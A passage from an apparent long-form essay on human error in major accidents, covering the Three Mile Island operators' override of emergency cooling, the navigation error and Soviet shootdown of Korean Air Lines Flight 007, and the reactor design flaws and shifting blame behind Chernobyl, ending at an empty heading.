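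The proposal then stalled over a technical question. The department that dealt with customers worried that longer injection might fill the pressurizer, which operators had learned to fear. In August 1978 one of its managers, Donald Hallman, asked another manager, Bruce Karrasch, to settle the question. Karrasch treated it as a routine request and did not answer it properly. Babcock & Wilcox had still sent its customers no new instruction when the accident at Three Mile Island happened.

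Others had also concluded that the pressurizer level could mislead operators. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, calculated how such reactors would behave with a small leak and sent his analysis, which reached that conclusion, to Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. An internal NRC memo made a similar point in January of that year. The Kemeny Commission also found that relief valves of this kind had failed 11 times before, nine of them in the open position. An operator who knew that record would have had good reason to suspect the valve, regardless of the indicator light.

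Davis-Besse also partly answers the selection problem, which is that investigators of a single catastrophe cannot easily tell whether its operators were unusually poor. Crews at two plants faced almost the same readings and made the same choice, but only one had a disaster, largely because the fuel at Three Mile Island was giving off more heat. The Davis-Besse crew also found the open valve far sooner. Since both crews made the same error, the training and instruments probably led ordinary operators into it. Nobody has counted the crews who met a stuck valve and left the injection running, so the error rate is unknown.

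### The Commission's two findings

The Kemeny Commission found that the plant's equipment was good enough to have kept the event minor, and that "inappropriate operator action" was the main factor in turning it into a serious accident. If the crew had left the injection pumps alone, the event would have been little more than an inconvenience for the owners. The Commission also held that falling pressure together with a steady temperature should have alerted the operators to a loss of coolant.

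The second finding is that other people had created the conditions for the error. Babcock & Wilcox trained operators on a simulator that was not programmed to show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, so the crew had never practised with that combination. Their written procedure for a leak listed a falling level as one of the signs. Training concentrated on large pipe breaks, in which water pours out and the diagnosis is obvious. The control room displayed hundreds of separate readings and gave operators little help in putting them together. In Reason's terms, these were latent conditions, and the active failure was Frederick cutting back the emergency cooling.

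The findings are compatible, because the first concerns what the operators did and the second why it seemed right to them. Frederick made a mistake rather than a slip, since he cut the flow on purpose to prevent a condition that the rules forbade. Most operators with his training would probably have done the same at that moment, and the Davis-Besse crew did. The defence is weaker after about 4:15, when the sump alarm, the burst disc and the hot pipe all pointed to a leak. Even then, the habit of accepting a hot pipe had developed under the company's management. Rogovin concluded that the principal deficiencies in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware. The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and used the accident to develop his theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some systems are so complex that such failures are bound to happen.

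### An automatic system that was right

The case against human judgment is stronger at Three Mile Island than at Tenerife, where there was no automatic system to rely on instead. At Three Mile Island, an automatic system correctly started the emergency cooling within about two minutes, and the operators cut it back. A rule against touching the injection pumps for the first few hours would have saved the core.

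The pumps started when they were needed because their designers had linked them to falling pressure, a reliable sign of this kind of leak. At some plants built by Westinghouse, another manufacturer, automatic injection started only when the pressure and the pressurizer level were both low. The Westinghouse designers had relied on the same belief that misled Frederick, that a circuit short of water always has a low level in its pressurizer. With a valve stuck open at the top of the pressurizer, the level would have stayed high and the pumps might never have started. In April 1979 the regulator told the owners of those plants to change the system so that low pressure alone would start injection.

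Other automatic equipment at Three Mile Island worked less well. No automatic system closed the block valve when the relief valve stuck open, so a person had to. Pumps in the containment building started automatically and sent radioactive water from the sump to a neighbouring building, where some radioactive gas escaped to the outside. Engineers had also expected operators to reduce the emergency injection at some point, because injection pumps left running indefinitely would have filled the pressurizer and forced water out through the safety valves. But the crew had no reliable test for when it was safe to reduce the injection.

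A misleading indicator also helped to cause the override. The operators gave too much weight to a light on the panel, an error called automation bias when it involves a machine's output, and too little to the automatic start of the pumps. They needed to know what each indicator measured. Telling them to trust the machines more would not have helped, because the equipment gave conflicting signals.

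### The harm

The accident destroyed the reactor. Engineers did not know the extent of the damage until 1982, when they lowered a camera into the vessel and found a large cavity where the upper part of the core had been. Later inspections showed that about half of the core had melted. The steel vessel held, and the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. Chernobyl had no comparable structure. The clean-up lasted until 1993, and Unit 2 never ran again.

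The accident killed nobody. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes it as the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but says its small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects on workers or the public. Federal scientists estimated that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 0.01 millisieverts, around a hundredth of a year's dose from natural sources. The Kemeny Commission considered mental stress the main effect on health. Two days after the accident the state governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the region.

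The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, cites more than a dozen epidemiological studies in support of the same view in *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. In 1990, Maureen Hatch and colleagues found no convincing link between radiation from the accident and cancer, but in 1997 Steve Wing and colleagues reanalysed the same data and argued that lung cancer and leukaemia had increased more in areas downwind. Evelyn Talbott and colleagues followed about 32,000 nearby residents until 1998 and found no consistent evidence that the releases had affected death rates. The doses were so low that any effect on cancer would probably be too small for such studies to detect.

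### What changed in control rooms

The NRC credits the accident with sweeping changes in operator training, human factors engineering, emergency planning and radiation protection. In the first of these, within weeks of the accident, the regulator told operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors not to rely on the pressurizer level alone, and to keep the injection running until they had met set conditions, including that the water was well below its boiling point.

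A longer programme followed in 1980. Plant owners had to install an indicator of the relief valve's actual position, a display of how far the water was from boiling, and instruments to detect a falling water level in the reactor vessel. They also had to review their control rooms for poor layout and confusing alarms, and provide a single screen showing the most important safety readings. Each shift gained a technical adviser with an engineering education, who was to stay back from the controls and assess the whole plant from the start of an accident, as Mehler had done when he arrived at six.

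The most fundamental change was to emergency procedures. Under the older ones, operators first decided which accident they were facing and then followed the instructions for it, so a wrong diagnosis led to wrong actions. The new procedures started from symptoms, such as water too close to boiling, and gave operators steps to restore cooling before they knew the cause. A crew following them would have kept the pumps running even after wrongly ruling out a leak. Training changed to match, and operators increasingly practised on simulators that copied their own control rooms, where they faced faults that developed in confusing ways.

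In December 1979 the industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates incident reports among them. The regulator set up an office to analyse operating experience and put Michelson in charge.

The record since then is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the reforms worked than it seems. By a rough count, American power reactors had operated for 500 reactor-years before the accident and have operated for more than 4,000 since without another on that scale. If the reforms had made no difference and one such accident was bound to happen in those 4,500 reactor-years, it had about a one in nine chance of falling in the first 500. Equipment also improved over the same period, as it did in aviation.

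Some warnings still went unheeded after 1979. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the water. Staff had seen deposits from the leak for years, and the regulator had let the owner postpone the inspection that revealed the damage.

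## Korean Air Lines 007, 1983: an airliner taken for a spy plane

Before dawn on 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter pilot fired two missiles at a Boeing 747 near Sakhalin, a Soviet island north of Japan. The aircraft was Korean Air Lines Flight 007, flying from New York to Seoul via Anchorage, Alaska. All 269 people aboard died. The crew had flown off course for more than five hours without noticing, and the error took them over Soviet territory. Soviet officers had tracked the airliner on and off for two hours and mistaken it for an American spy plane.

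### What the flight recorders changed

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying, investigated twice. It wrote its first report, in December 1983, without the flight recorders. Soviet divers had salvaged them within about two months of the shootdown, according to the *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* from ICAO's second report in 1993. The Soviet government kept this secret. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release* credits the Russian newspaper Izvestia with exposing the cover-up. Russia gave ICAO the recorders' tapes in January 1993, and also supplied recordings of Soviet commanders and pilots talking to one another that night.

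The 1983 investigators could offer only hypotheses about the route. The crew may have held one compass heading all the way, or entered a starting position with the longitude wrong by ten degrees. In *Letter to Lee H. Hamilton from J. Edward Fox*, Fox, a State Department official, doubted that anyone could be more certain without the flight recorders. Once it had the recorders, ICAO could confirm that the crew had held one heading.

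The new evidence also contradicted the Soviet account of the interception. In 1983 the Soviet authorities claimed that the airliner's navigation lights were off, according to The Irish Times' *New chief ordered 1983 attack*, but on the recordings the fighter pilot reports that they were on. ICAO also found that nobody on the Soviet side had tried to radio the airliner. The Soviet tapes matched what American and Japanese stations had intercepted in 1983, which makes later tampering unlikely. ICAO's governing council published the investigators' report without endorsing it, according to a British diplomatic telegram, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993).

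### How the crew flew off course

Flight 007 left Anchorage at 13:00 Universal Time, which is used for all times below. Sakhalin was 12 hours ahead. At 13:02 a controller cleared the crew to fly direct to Bethel, a radio beacon near Alaska's west coast, when they were able. They turned to a compass heading of about 245 degrees with the autopilot engaged.

In heading mode, the autopilot kept the aircraft pointing in the compass direction the crew had selected, wherever the wind carried it. For the ocean crossing, the crew should have connected the autopilot to the inertial navigation system (INS), which calculates an aircraft's position from its movements and can steer it along a planned line between waypoints, the fixed points that make up a route. Turning a switch selected the INS, but the INS took control only if the aircraft was within 7.5 nautical miles (14 kilometres) of the planned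 line. If the aircraft was farther away and still diverging, the autopilot kept holding the old heading.

ICAO concluded that the crew either never turned the switch or turned it too late, and then failed to notice. The evidence is in the compass record. The INS steers by true north, and along this route the difference between true and magnetic north changed by more than 30 degrees. Under INS control, the compass heading would have shifted throughout the flight, but the recorded heading stayed the same from three minutes after take-off until the attack.

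The panel that displayed the autopilot's other modes had no light for heading mode, and ICAO considered that this had deprived the crew of a useful cue. In Reason's terms, forgetting to switch modes would have been a lapse, and the missing light was a latent condition.

The navigation display also looked normal at a glance. The INS still calculated the aircraft's position correctly, but it registered each waypoint as passed when the aircraft drew level with it, no matter how far to one side the aircraft was. The time remaining to the next waypoint counted down to zero as usual because the INS calculated it along the planned line.

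The distance to the next waypoint showed the error clearly only late in each leg. An aircraft 50 nautical miles to one side of its route at the start of a 300-mile leg is about 304 miles from the next waypoint (√(300² + 50²)), and few people would notice the extra four miles. But as the aircraft drew level with the waypoint, the distance should have fallen almost to zero, and it could not fall below the sideways error. The navigation manuals told crews to compare their position with their clearance at each ocean waypoint and plot it on a chart. Either check would have exposed the problem.

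The crew missed other clues. They passed 12 nautical miles north of Bethel 49 minutes into the flight, although a working INS should have drifted by less than two miles an hour. At the next three waypoints they were about 60, 100 and 160 miles off the route. They could not reach Anchorage on their short-range radio, so the crew of Korean Air Lines Flight 015, which had left 14 minutes after them, relayed their reports.

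At 18:05 the crews of Flight 007 and Flight 015 compared winds. Both believed they were on the same airway, four minutes apart. Flight 007 had a light wind from the south-west, while Flight 015 had a stronger one from the north-east. The crew of Flight 015 asked why they had a tailwind and Flight 007 did not. After a pause, someone on Flight 007 answered, "maybe it can be so."

ICAO took this as a sign that the crew had lost some awareness of their situation, and suggested fatigue as one reason. The crew had flown from Seoul to Anchorage, on to New York and back to Anchorage in a few days, crossing many time zones, and had rested for less than 12 hours before the last flight. This makes fatigue plausible, but their duty time was within legal limits and nobody could measure their fatigue afterwards.

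Other crews made the same error. ICAO reviewed 101 reports of INS errors that pilots had submitted to a NASA safety scheme. In almost 12 per cent of them, a crew had strayed because they did not notice that the autopilot was holding a heading. Most ended up less than 60 nautical miles off course, but one crew strayed 250 miles in May 1983 and blamed complacency, boredom and fatigue. In September 1983, another crew discovered the error after about two hours, when the flight engineer asked about the aircraft's position. Pilots choose whether to report such incidents, so the figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate, but they show that the crew of Flight 007 need not have been unusually careless. Flight 007 strayed much farther than most of these flights, and towards defended territory.

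People on the ground did not catch the error either. When the Anchorage controller ended radar service at 13:27, the aircraft was already six miles north of its route, but he had no duty to tell the crew. The error had grown by the time the aircraft reached Bethel, where a military radar recorded it, but civil controllers were not required to watch that radar's display.

The voice recording gives no sign that anyone knew about the wrong course or the fighters. The crew chatted in a relaxed way, and the first officer found the flight tedious. Some writers have still argued that the crew strayed on purpose to spy or to provoke a Soviet reaction.

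### One radar track for two aircraft

That night an American RC-135, a four-engined jet that gathered electronic intelligence, was circling north-east of the Kamchatka Peninsula to monitor a Soviet missile test. Flight 007 passed south of it at about 16:00. The two aircraft came no closer than 75 nautical miles (139 kilometres), but ICAO found that Soviet radar operators confused them and plotted only one track. When the airliner headed for Kamchatka, the air defence command assumed it was the RC-135.

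This assumption helped spoil the first interception. Soviet radar operators lost the aircraft at 16:37, and the plotting team drew it turning south because earlier intruders had done so. Controllers sent fighters east to meet it. When radar contact returned nine minutes later, the airliner was still flying south-west, so they had to turn the fighters round. The fighters never caught up, and returned to base at 17:06. Aleksandr Zuyev, a Soviet pilot who later defected, claimed that gales had disabled the main radar ten days earlier and that local officials had falsely reported it repaired. ICAO received no recordings from Kamchatka, so it could not check what the fighters and controllers said to each other.

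Officers on Sakhalin treated a guess from Kamchatka as more certain than it was. At 17:27 they heard that an RC-135 had violated the border and was coming their way, but that identification was still provisional, and the Kamchatka plots marked the plane with a code for one unidentified aircraft. When the Sakhalin radars picked it up at 17:45, operators gave it a code for one military aircraft, although no pilot had seen it in the meantime.

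### The pursuit over Sakhalin

Some officers had doubts from the start. The aircraft's steady course puzzled Captain Solodkov, who said, "I don't think the enemy is stupid, can it be one of ours?" The officers had already checked for Soviet aircraft in the area and found none. At 17:53 they received an order to treat the aircraft as a combat target and destroy it if it violated the border.

The best-known exchange was between General Valeri Kamensky, who commanded air defence in the Soviet Far East, and General Anatoly Kornukov, his subordinate at the Sokol air base. Phillips (2011), in a column for The Moscow Times, recounts it without naming them. Kamensky wanted to identify the aircraft because it might be civilian. "What civilian?" Kornukov replied. "It flew over Kamchatka!" He said he was ordering an attack if it crossed the border. His reason was weak, because a lost airliner could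 fly over Kamchatka as easily as a spy plane could. Kornukov dismissed his superior's doubt, whereas at Tenerife juniors hesitated to press a senior.

Osipovich, flying a Sukhoi Su-15, had been following the airliner since about 18:00. His controllers told him to identify it and to stay ready to attack immediately. They warned other controllers not to bring fighters up directly behind it because of the cannon in its tail, although neither an RC-135 nor a 747 has one. At 18:08 he reported that he could see the target from about five kilometres away but could not tell its type in the dark.

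The officers then relied on tests that could not distinguish a spy plane from an airliner. Someone suggested that four condensation trails would mean an RC-135, but a 747 also has four engines. Osipovich sent an electronic challenge that only Soviet aircraft could answer and got no reply. This made it less likely that the plane was Soviet, but no foreign plane, civil or military, could have answered.

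At 18:09 an officer ordered the target destroyed, then told the controller to wait for it to cross the border because others were worried about firing over the high seas. The airliner re-entered Soviet airspace by 18:16. A minute later an officer of the air defence command mentioned that it might be a passenger aircraft, and the officers began discussing its lights. An officer confirmed the order to destroy it, saying, "If there are no lights it cannot be a passenger [aircraft]."

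Checking the lights was a more useful test, because a spy plane would be less likely to fly with them on. At 18:18 the controllers asked Osipovich about them, and he reported that the navigation lights and flashing beacon were on. For the next few minutes his orders were to warn the aircraft and force it to land. He flashed his own lights, and at 18:21 reported that he had fired a burst from his cannon. The airliner's crew noticed neither signal. ICAO could not determine the fighter's position at the time.

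The crew had asked controllers in Tokyo for permission to climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet. They began the climb shortly after 18:20, which slowed the aircraft, and Osipovich overshot it. ICAO found that Soviet officers took this for evasion, which strengthened their belief that the aircraft was an RC-135. At 18:22 they again ordered it destroyed. The airliner was about to leave the island, and Kornukov complained that while his men wasted time it would "fly right out". ICAO concluded that time had become the most important consideration, and that some doubt about the aircraft's identity apparently remained. Osipovich reported that he was falling back to use missiles, and launched two at about 18:25:30. The first exploded near the airliner about half a minute later.

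### The point of no return

The Soviet commanders could not stop the attack once the missiles were launched. One missile homed in on the heat of the engines, so nobody could call it back. The commanders had issued their final order about three and a half minutes earlier and could have cancelled it by radio until the launch, as they had done with a similar order at 18:09.

The airliner's crew probably had their last good chance to correct their course during the exchange about winds at 18:05, when they were still outside Soviet airspace and 11 minutes from Sakhalin's. If they had checked their position and turned south, the order to fire at the border would probably never have applied.

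Under the threshold formula from the first section, the report that the aircraft's lights were on looks important. Suppose the officers began with odds of 19 to 1 (95 per cent) that the aircraft was military, which was not absurd after a year of American intrusions, and that an airliner was ten times as likely as a spy plane to fly with its lights on. The report would have lowered the odds to 19 to 10, or about 66 per cent. With 269 people aboard an airliner, firing would then have been the better choice only if stopping a spy plane was worth more than 269 × 10/19, or about 140 lives, not counting the spy plane's crew. The aircraft was leaving and had attacked nobody, so letting a spy plane escape would have meant a loss of secrets and some humiliation.

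### What Osipovich said he saw

The Soviet pilot gave conflicting accounts in several interviews. According to ICAO's summary of the January 1991 Izvestia articles, he said that he had no idea it was a passenger aircraft and could not identify the type, because Soviet pilots did not study foreign civil aircraft. A few months later he told South Korean television that he had known it was a commercial plane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knew It Was KAL Jet, Soviet Pilot Tells TV*. In 1996 he told The New York Times that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised the plane as a Boeing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Pilot That Shot Down KAL 007 Speaks* reports that he admitted not telling his controllers this. He explained that they had not asked, and that a civilian aircraft was easy to convert for military use. The Spokesman-Review reports that he still insisted it had been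 a spy flight with no civilian passengers.

The recordings made that night are better evidence than memories recorded years later. In them, the pilot reports that he cannot identify the aircraft in the dark, and they place him no closer to it than 4.5 to 5 kilometres. A 747's two rows of windows are roughly 2.5 metres apart, so from 5 kilometres the gap between them spans less than two minutes of arc. The limit of normal eyesight is about one minute, so he might just have made out the two rows if passengers had left the blinds open. But ICAO notes that the Soviet radar plots did not match either the transcripts or his recollections of where he had flown, so the distance is uncertain.

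If the fighter pilot's later account is true, he had the information his commanders most needed, and nobody asked him for it. Controllers asked about lights and position, and he answered. They could have asked about the aircraft's size or windows in seconds. It is less clear whether the answer would have stopped the attack, since the pilot said that it made no difference to him.

He also did not call the airliner on the international distress frequency, 121.5 megahertz. He told Izvestia that he had no time, and that retuning his radio would have cut him off from his ground command. Hughes (1996) reports a different reason in *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007*, that the Koreans would not have understood Russian. His warning shots were probably useless. He said he had fired more than 200 armour-piercing rounds without tracers, which would have been nearly invisible at night. Russian defence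 officials, however, told ICAO that Soviet fighters routinely carried some tracer rounds.

### Why the commanders fired

President Ronald Reagan's administration accused the Soviet Union of knowingly shooting down an airliner. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*, American intelligence soon learned from intercepted messages that the Soviets had believed it was a spy plane. Hughes, a former assistant secretary of state, rejects this, arguing that Soviet monitors had given the two aircraft separate tracking numbers, that an RC-135 looks unlike a 747, and that the real RC-135 was already back on the ground in Alaska. His first point conflicts with ICAO's finding that there was only one track, and the last matters only if the Soviet officers knew where the RC-135 was. The recorded arguments also make little sense if everyone knew the plane was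 an airliner.

Even if the Soviet commanders sincerely believed the airliner was a spy plane, they had poor grounds for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007*, a commentary on the ICAO report, argues that the aircraft was flying higher and faster than anyone had seen an RC-135 fly, and that one officer repeatedly urged caution because it had flown so straight for so long. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the commanders interpreted each new sign to fit what they already believed, and they treated even an airliner's routine climb as evidence of guilt.

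Time pressure explains part of this. After 18:16 the airliner had only minutes left over Sakhalin, which fits the lack of a proper identification. But the officers had been following the aircraft since before 17:45 and had decided at 17:53 to destroy it at the border. They were also short of time only because they wanted to shoot it down before it left.

Fear of punishment may explain why they were unwilling. In April 1983 American naval aircraft had flown over Soviet bases in the Kuril Islands, and the authorities dismissed or reprimanded officials who had failed to shoot them down. An officer on Sakhalin could lose his career by letting an intruder escape, while the harm from a mistaken attack would fall on strangers. This would make his personal threshold for firing far lower than the one calculated above. The evidence is circumstantial, because it concerns the treatment of other officers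 rather than what these officers were thinking. Kornukov, who was not punished and later commanded the Russian air force, maintained that he had given the right order.

The Soviet air defence forces had also performed poorly in an earlier shootdown. On 20 April 1978, Korean Air Lines Flight 902, a Boeing 707 flying from Paris to Seoul, went off course near the North Pole and entered Soviet airspace over the Kola Peninsula. Alexander Bosov, the pilot of a Soviet Su-15, tried to persuade his superiors that the airliner was not a military threat, but they ordered him to fire. A missile tore off part of the left wing, and two of the 109 people aboard died. Soviet radar operators lost the damaged aircraft as it descended, and its captain eventually landed on a frozen lake. He said he had slowed down and switched on his lights to show he would follow the fighter, but according to Soviet reports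 he had ignored commands.

In 1978, Soviet commanders heard a pilot's doubts about Flight 902 and ordered him to fire anyway, so one more report from Osipovich might not have saved Flight 007. Flight 902 was also a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace by accident, and this recent example should have made officers in 1983 think it more likely that the same thing had happened again.

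The order of 17:53 probably explains the most about the shootdown. It let officers decide whether to fire based on the aircraft's position, which they could read from a radar plot, rather than its identity. The order was also why they held fire at 18:09. Once the airliner had crossed into Soviet airspace, however, firing was the expected action, and anyone with doubts had to argue for an exception. ICAO could not even determine whether the aircraft was still in Soviet airspace when the missiles struck. Soviet officers did sometimes resist such expectations, and later that month one of them correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false.

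### Article 3 bis and GPS

In May 1984 ICAO's member states agreed to add Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation. Under the article, governments must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and must not endanger the people aboard when intercepting them. Governments may still order an intruding civil aircraft to land, and they keep their rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence. The article came into force in October 1998, after 102 states had ratified it.

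The article would not necessarily have saved Flight 007, because the Soviet commanders thought they were attacking a military aircraft. A ban on shooting at airliners works only if someone identifies the airliner first. ICAO addressed that problem more directly by changing its technical rules on interception. It published a manual on intercepting civil aircraft in 1984, amended several annexes to the convention with effect from 1986, and issued a second edition of the manual in 1990, after an American warship had shot down Iran Air 655.

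Two weeks after the shootdown, the Reagan administration announced that civilians would have free use of the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation network, once it was ready. Its designers had already planned a civilian signal, so the announcement mainly guaranteed access. GPS might not have helped this crew much. They were some 360 miles off course when they were attacked, according to *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993), and their inertial navigation system (INS) could have shown them this. A more direct remedy came in later airliners, most of which show pilots when the autopilot is only holding a heading.

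## Chernobyl, 1986: the test, the operators and the reactor they were given

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded during a safety test on 26 April 1986, a few seconds after an operator pressed the button that was supposed to shut it down. The station was in Soviet Ukraine, about 100 kilometres north of Kiev. The explosion killed one worker at once and another within hours, and radioactive material spread over much of Europe. In an extract from his book *Reactor Accidents*, published in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, David Mosey counts 28 further deaths from acute radiation poisoning, and nine children who later died of thyroid cancer.

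The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), put most of the blame on the operators in its first report, INSAG-1 (September 1986). Its second report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, moved much of the blame to the reactor's designers. INSAG-7 also contains the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl.

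### How the reactor worked

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which atoms of uranium split and release neutrons that split more atoms. Power is steady when each generation of neutrons is as large as the last. Reactivity measures the departure from that balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons.

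People can control a reactor only because a small share of the neutrons, roughly half a per cent at Chernobyl, emerge seconds after the atoms split. While reactivity stays below that share, the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons, so power changes slowly. Once reactivity exceeds it, the reaction can grow without them. A neutron generation in this type of reactor lasts about a thousandth of a second, so if each generation is 0.5 per cent larger than the last, power multiplies by 1.005^1000, or almost 150, in one second.

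The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which about 1,700 vertical tubes of fuel and water pass through a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres wide. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. In most other designs water slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens when the water turns to steam. In an RBMK the water mainly absorbs neutrons. When it turns to steam it absorbs fewer of them, while the graphite keeps slowing the rest, so the power rises and produces more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids" and call this tendency a positive void coefficient.

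The reactor's tendency to gain reactivity as its cooling water turned to steam grew stronger as the fuel aged and staff removed the fixed absorbers installed with the first load. By April 1986 only one remained in reactor 4. According to INSAG-7, losing all the water from an RBMK with its usual partly used fuel would add reactivity equal to four or five times the fraction of delayed neutrons. At high power, rising fuel temperature counteracted this, because hot fuel absorbs more neutrons. At low power, a small rise in heat produced far more steam by volume, so the steam effect outweighed the fuel effect. Steinberg's commission found no calculations or measurements of how the reactor behaved below half power.

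The chain reaction also produces xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Most of it forms over several hours as radioactive iodine decays. At steady power, xenon disappears as fast as it forms, partly because neutrons destroy it. After a cut in power, fewer neutrons destroy it, but the iodine produced at higher power is still decaying, so xenon accumulates for some hours and suppresses the chain reaction. Operators compensate for this effect, called xenon poisoning, by pulling out control rods.

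The operating reactivity margin measures the absorbing capacity of the rods in the core, counted in standard rods. Twenty rods that each had half their full effect would give a margin of ten. Reactor 4 had 211 rods. If the margin fell below 26, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and if it fell below 15, they had to shut the reactor down. Operators thought the rule ensured they had enough rods to keep power evenly spread through the large core. They did not know that a low margin also strengthened the void coefficient and made an emergency shutdown dangerous.

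The shape of the control rods made a shutdown dangerous. Most of them had 4.5 metres of graphite hanging below the absorbing section. The graphite kept water out of the channel when an operator raised the absorber. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction sped up at the bottom of the core before enough of the absorber had entered at the top to have much effect. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so they took about three seconds to clear the lower column and 18 seconds to go all the way in. Engineers call this defect the positive scram effect; a scram is an emergency shutdown.

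The effect mattered only when most of the rods were up. In calculations made after the accident and cited by Steinberg's commission, a scram with a margin of about 30 rods strongly reduced reactivity. With a margin of about 15, it reduced reactivity only slightly in the first six seconds, and with seven it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

### 25 and 26 April

The test concerned how to power the cooling pumps in a power cut. If the station lost its outside electricity, diesel generators would take over, but they needed time to start. Until then, the designers planned to run the pumps on electricity from the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops. Reactor 4 had gone into service in December 1983 although nobody had tested this arrangement on it. Earlier trials at the station had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly, and engineers wanted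 to try an improved regulator during a planned maintenance shutdown.

The crew began to reduce power at 01:06 on 25 April, and by 03:47 the reactor was producing 1,600 megawatts (MW) of heat, half its maximum. At 14:00 staff disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test programme required. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to keep supplying power, and they could not resume the shutdown until 23:10. INSAG-7 states that the reactor ran at half power without emergency cooling for about 11 hours. In the commission's chronology, the delay lasted a little over nine hours, and the 11 hours are the time from the disconnection to the explosion.

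INSAG attributed the later instability partly to this long spell at half power, but the rise in the computed margin, from 13.2 rods at 07:10 to 16.8 at 15:20 and 26 at 23:10, suggests that the xenon had time to clear. The delay may have done more harm by pushing the test past the midnight change of shift. Mosey points out that the crew who carried out the test were not the one originally assigned to it, though he leaves open how much that contributed.

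The test was planned for a power of 700 to 1,000 MW. At 00:28 the reactor was at about 500 MW, and Leonid Toptunov, the engineer at its controls, was switching it from one automatic control system to another. Power fell to about 30 MW. He began to raise it again, which meant withdrawing more control rods because xenon was accumulating again. By about 01:00 the reactor was steady at 200 MW, about 6 per cent of its maximum. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, decided that this was enough power for the test.

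At 01:22:30 the plant's computer stored a set of readings. Engineers at another power station later used them to calculate a margin of eight rods, but nobody in the control room had that figure. At 01:23:04 the crew cut off steam to the turbine and the test began. Four of the eight main pumps slowed down with the turbine, and an automatic regulator kept the power steady. Thirty-six seconds after the test began, Toptunov pressed the shutdown button, AZ-5, on the orders of the shift supervisor, Aleksandr Akimov.

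Three seconds later alarms signalled that power was too high and rising too fast. Fuel near the bottom of the core broke up and burst the tubes that held it. The reactor's enclosure could withstand the steam from only two burst tubes, and the pressure lifted its 2,000-tonne cover, which tore the remaining tubes apart. The rods jammed about halfway down. With the tubes broken, water throughout the core flashed to steam, and the void effect pushed the power higher still. Mosey gives estimates of the peak ranging from 140 to 400 times full power.

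Much of this sequence comes from computer models, because most of the instruments recorded too slowly to follow it. The models are very sensitive to their starting assumptions. Steinberg's commission reported that in one model, a 20 per cent change in the initial distribution of power raised the number of fuel assemblies at breaking point from 5 to 40, when three or four would have been enough to wreck the reactor. The institute that designed the RBMK calculated that the rods alone could not have caused the accident, and suggested additional causes such as failing pumps. The commission noted that after four years of investigation nobody had published quantitative proof of any of these. INSAG did not commit itself on what started the surge, but considered the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor".

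### The charges of 1986 and 1992

INSAG based its first report on the account that a Soviet delegation, led by the scientist Valery Legasov, gave at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. The delegates described an extremely improbable combination of violations by the operators but did not mention the defect in the control rods. INSAG's members could not check the rules that the operators had supposedly broken, and they found the account plausible. Six years later they re-examined the alleged violations.

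| Charge in INSAG-1 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The crew ran the reactor below 700 MW, which the rules forbade. | No rule forbade it, though one should have. INSAG had relied on oral statements by Soviet experts. |
| An operator's error caused the fall to 30 MW. | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have been at fault. |
| The crew broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling. | The chief engineer had authorised it. It did not affect the accident, but leaving the system off for so long showed a poor attitude to safety. |
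| The crew blocked a signal that would have saved the reactor by shutting it down when the second turbine stopped. | Procedures required them to block it at low power. The signal might well have destroyed the reactor sooner. |
| The crew disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums. | They failed to select the stricter of two settings, a technical breach, but the other setting still gave protection. |
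| The crew ran all eight main pumps at full flow. | No rule forbade running eight, but the flow through some of them was above the limit. |
| The crew let the reactivity margin fall too low. | They did, and this was more dangerous than INSAG had realised. |

Steinberg's commission was a little stricter than INSAG about the emergency cooling system. It found that one procedure required the system to be ready whenever the circuit was hot, while another let the chief engineer switch off its automatic start, so the staff broke the first procedure by following the second.

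Some Soviet specialists had known the likely cause well before the Vienna meeting. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wrote to the institute's director that the core's design was at fault, not the staff's actions. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the institute then reviewed 13 possible explanations and found that only the rods, together with the void effect, fitted the data. The same institute was responsible for preparing the report that Legasov delivered, and Steinberg said he still did not understand why.

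### What the designers knew

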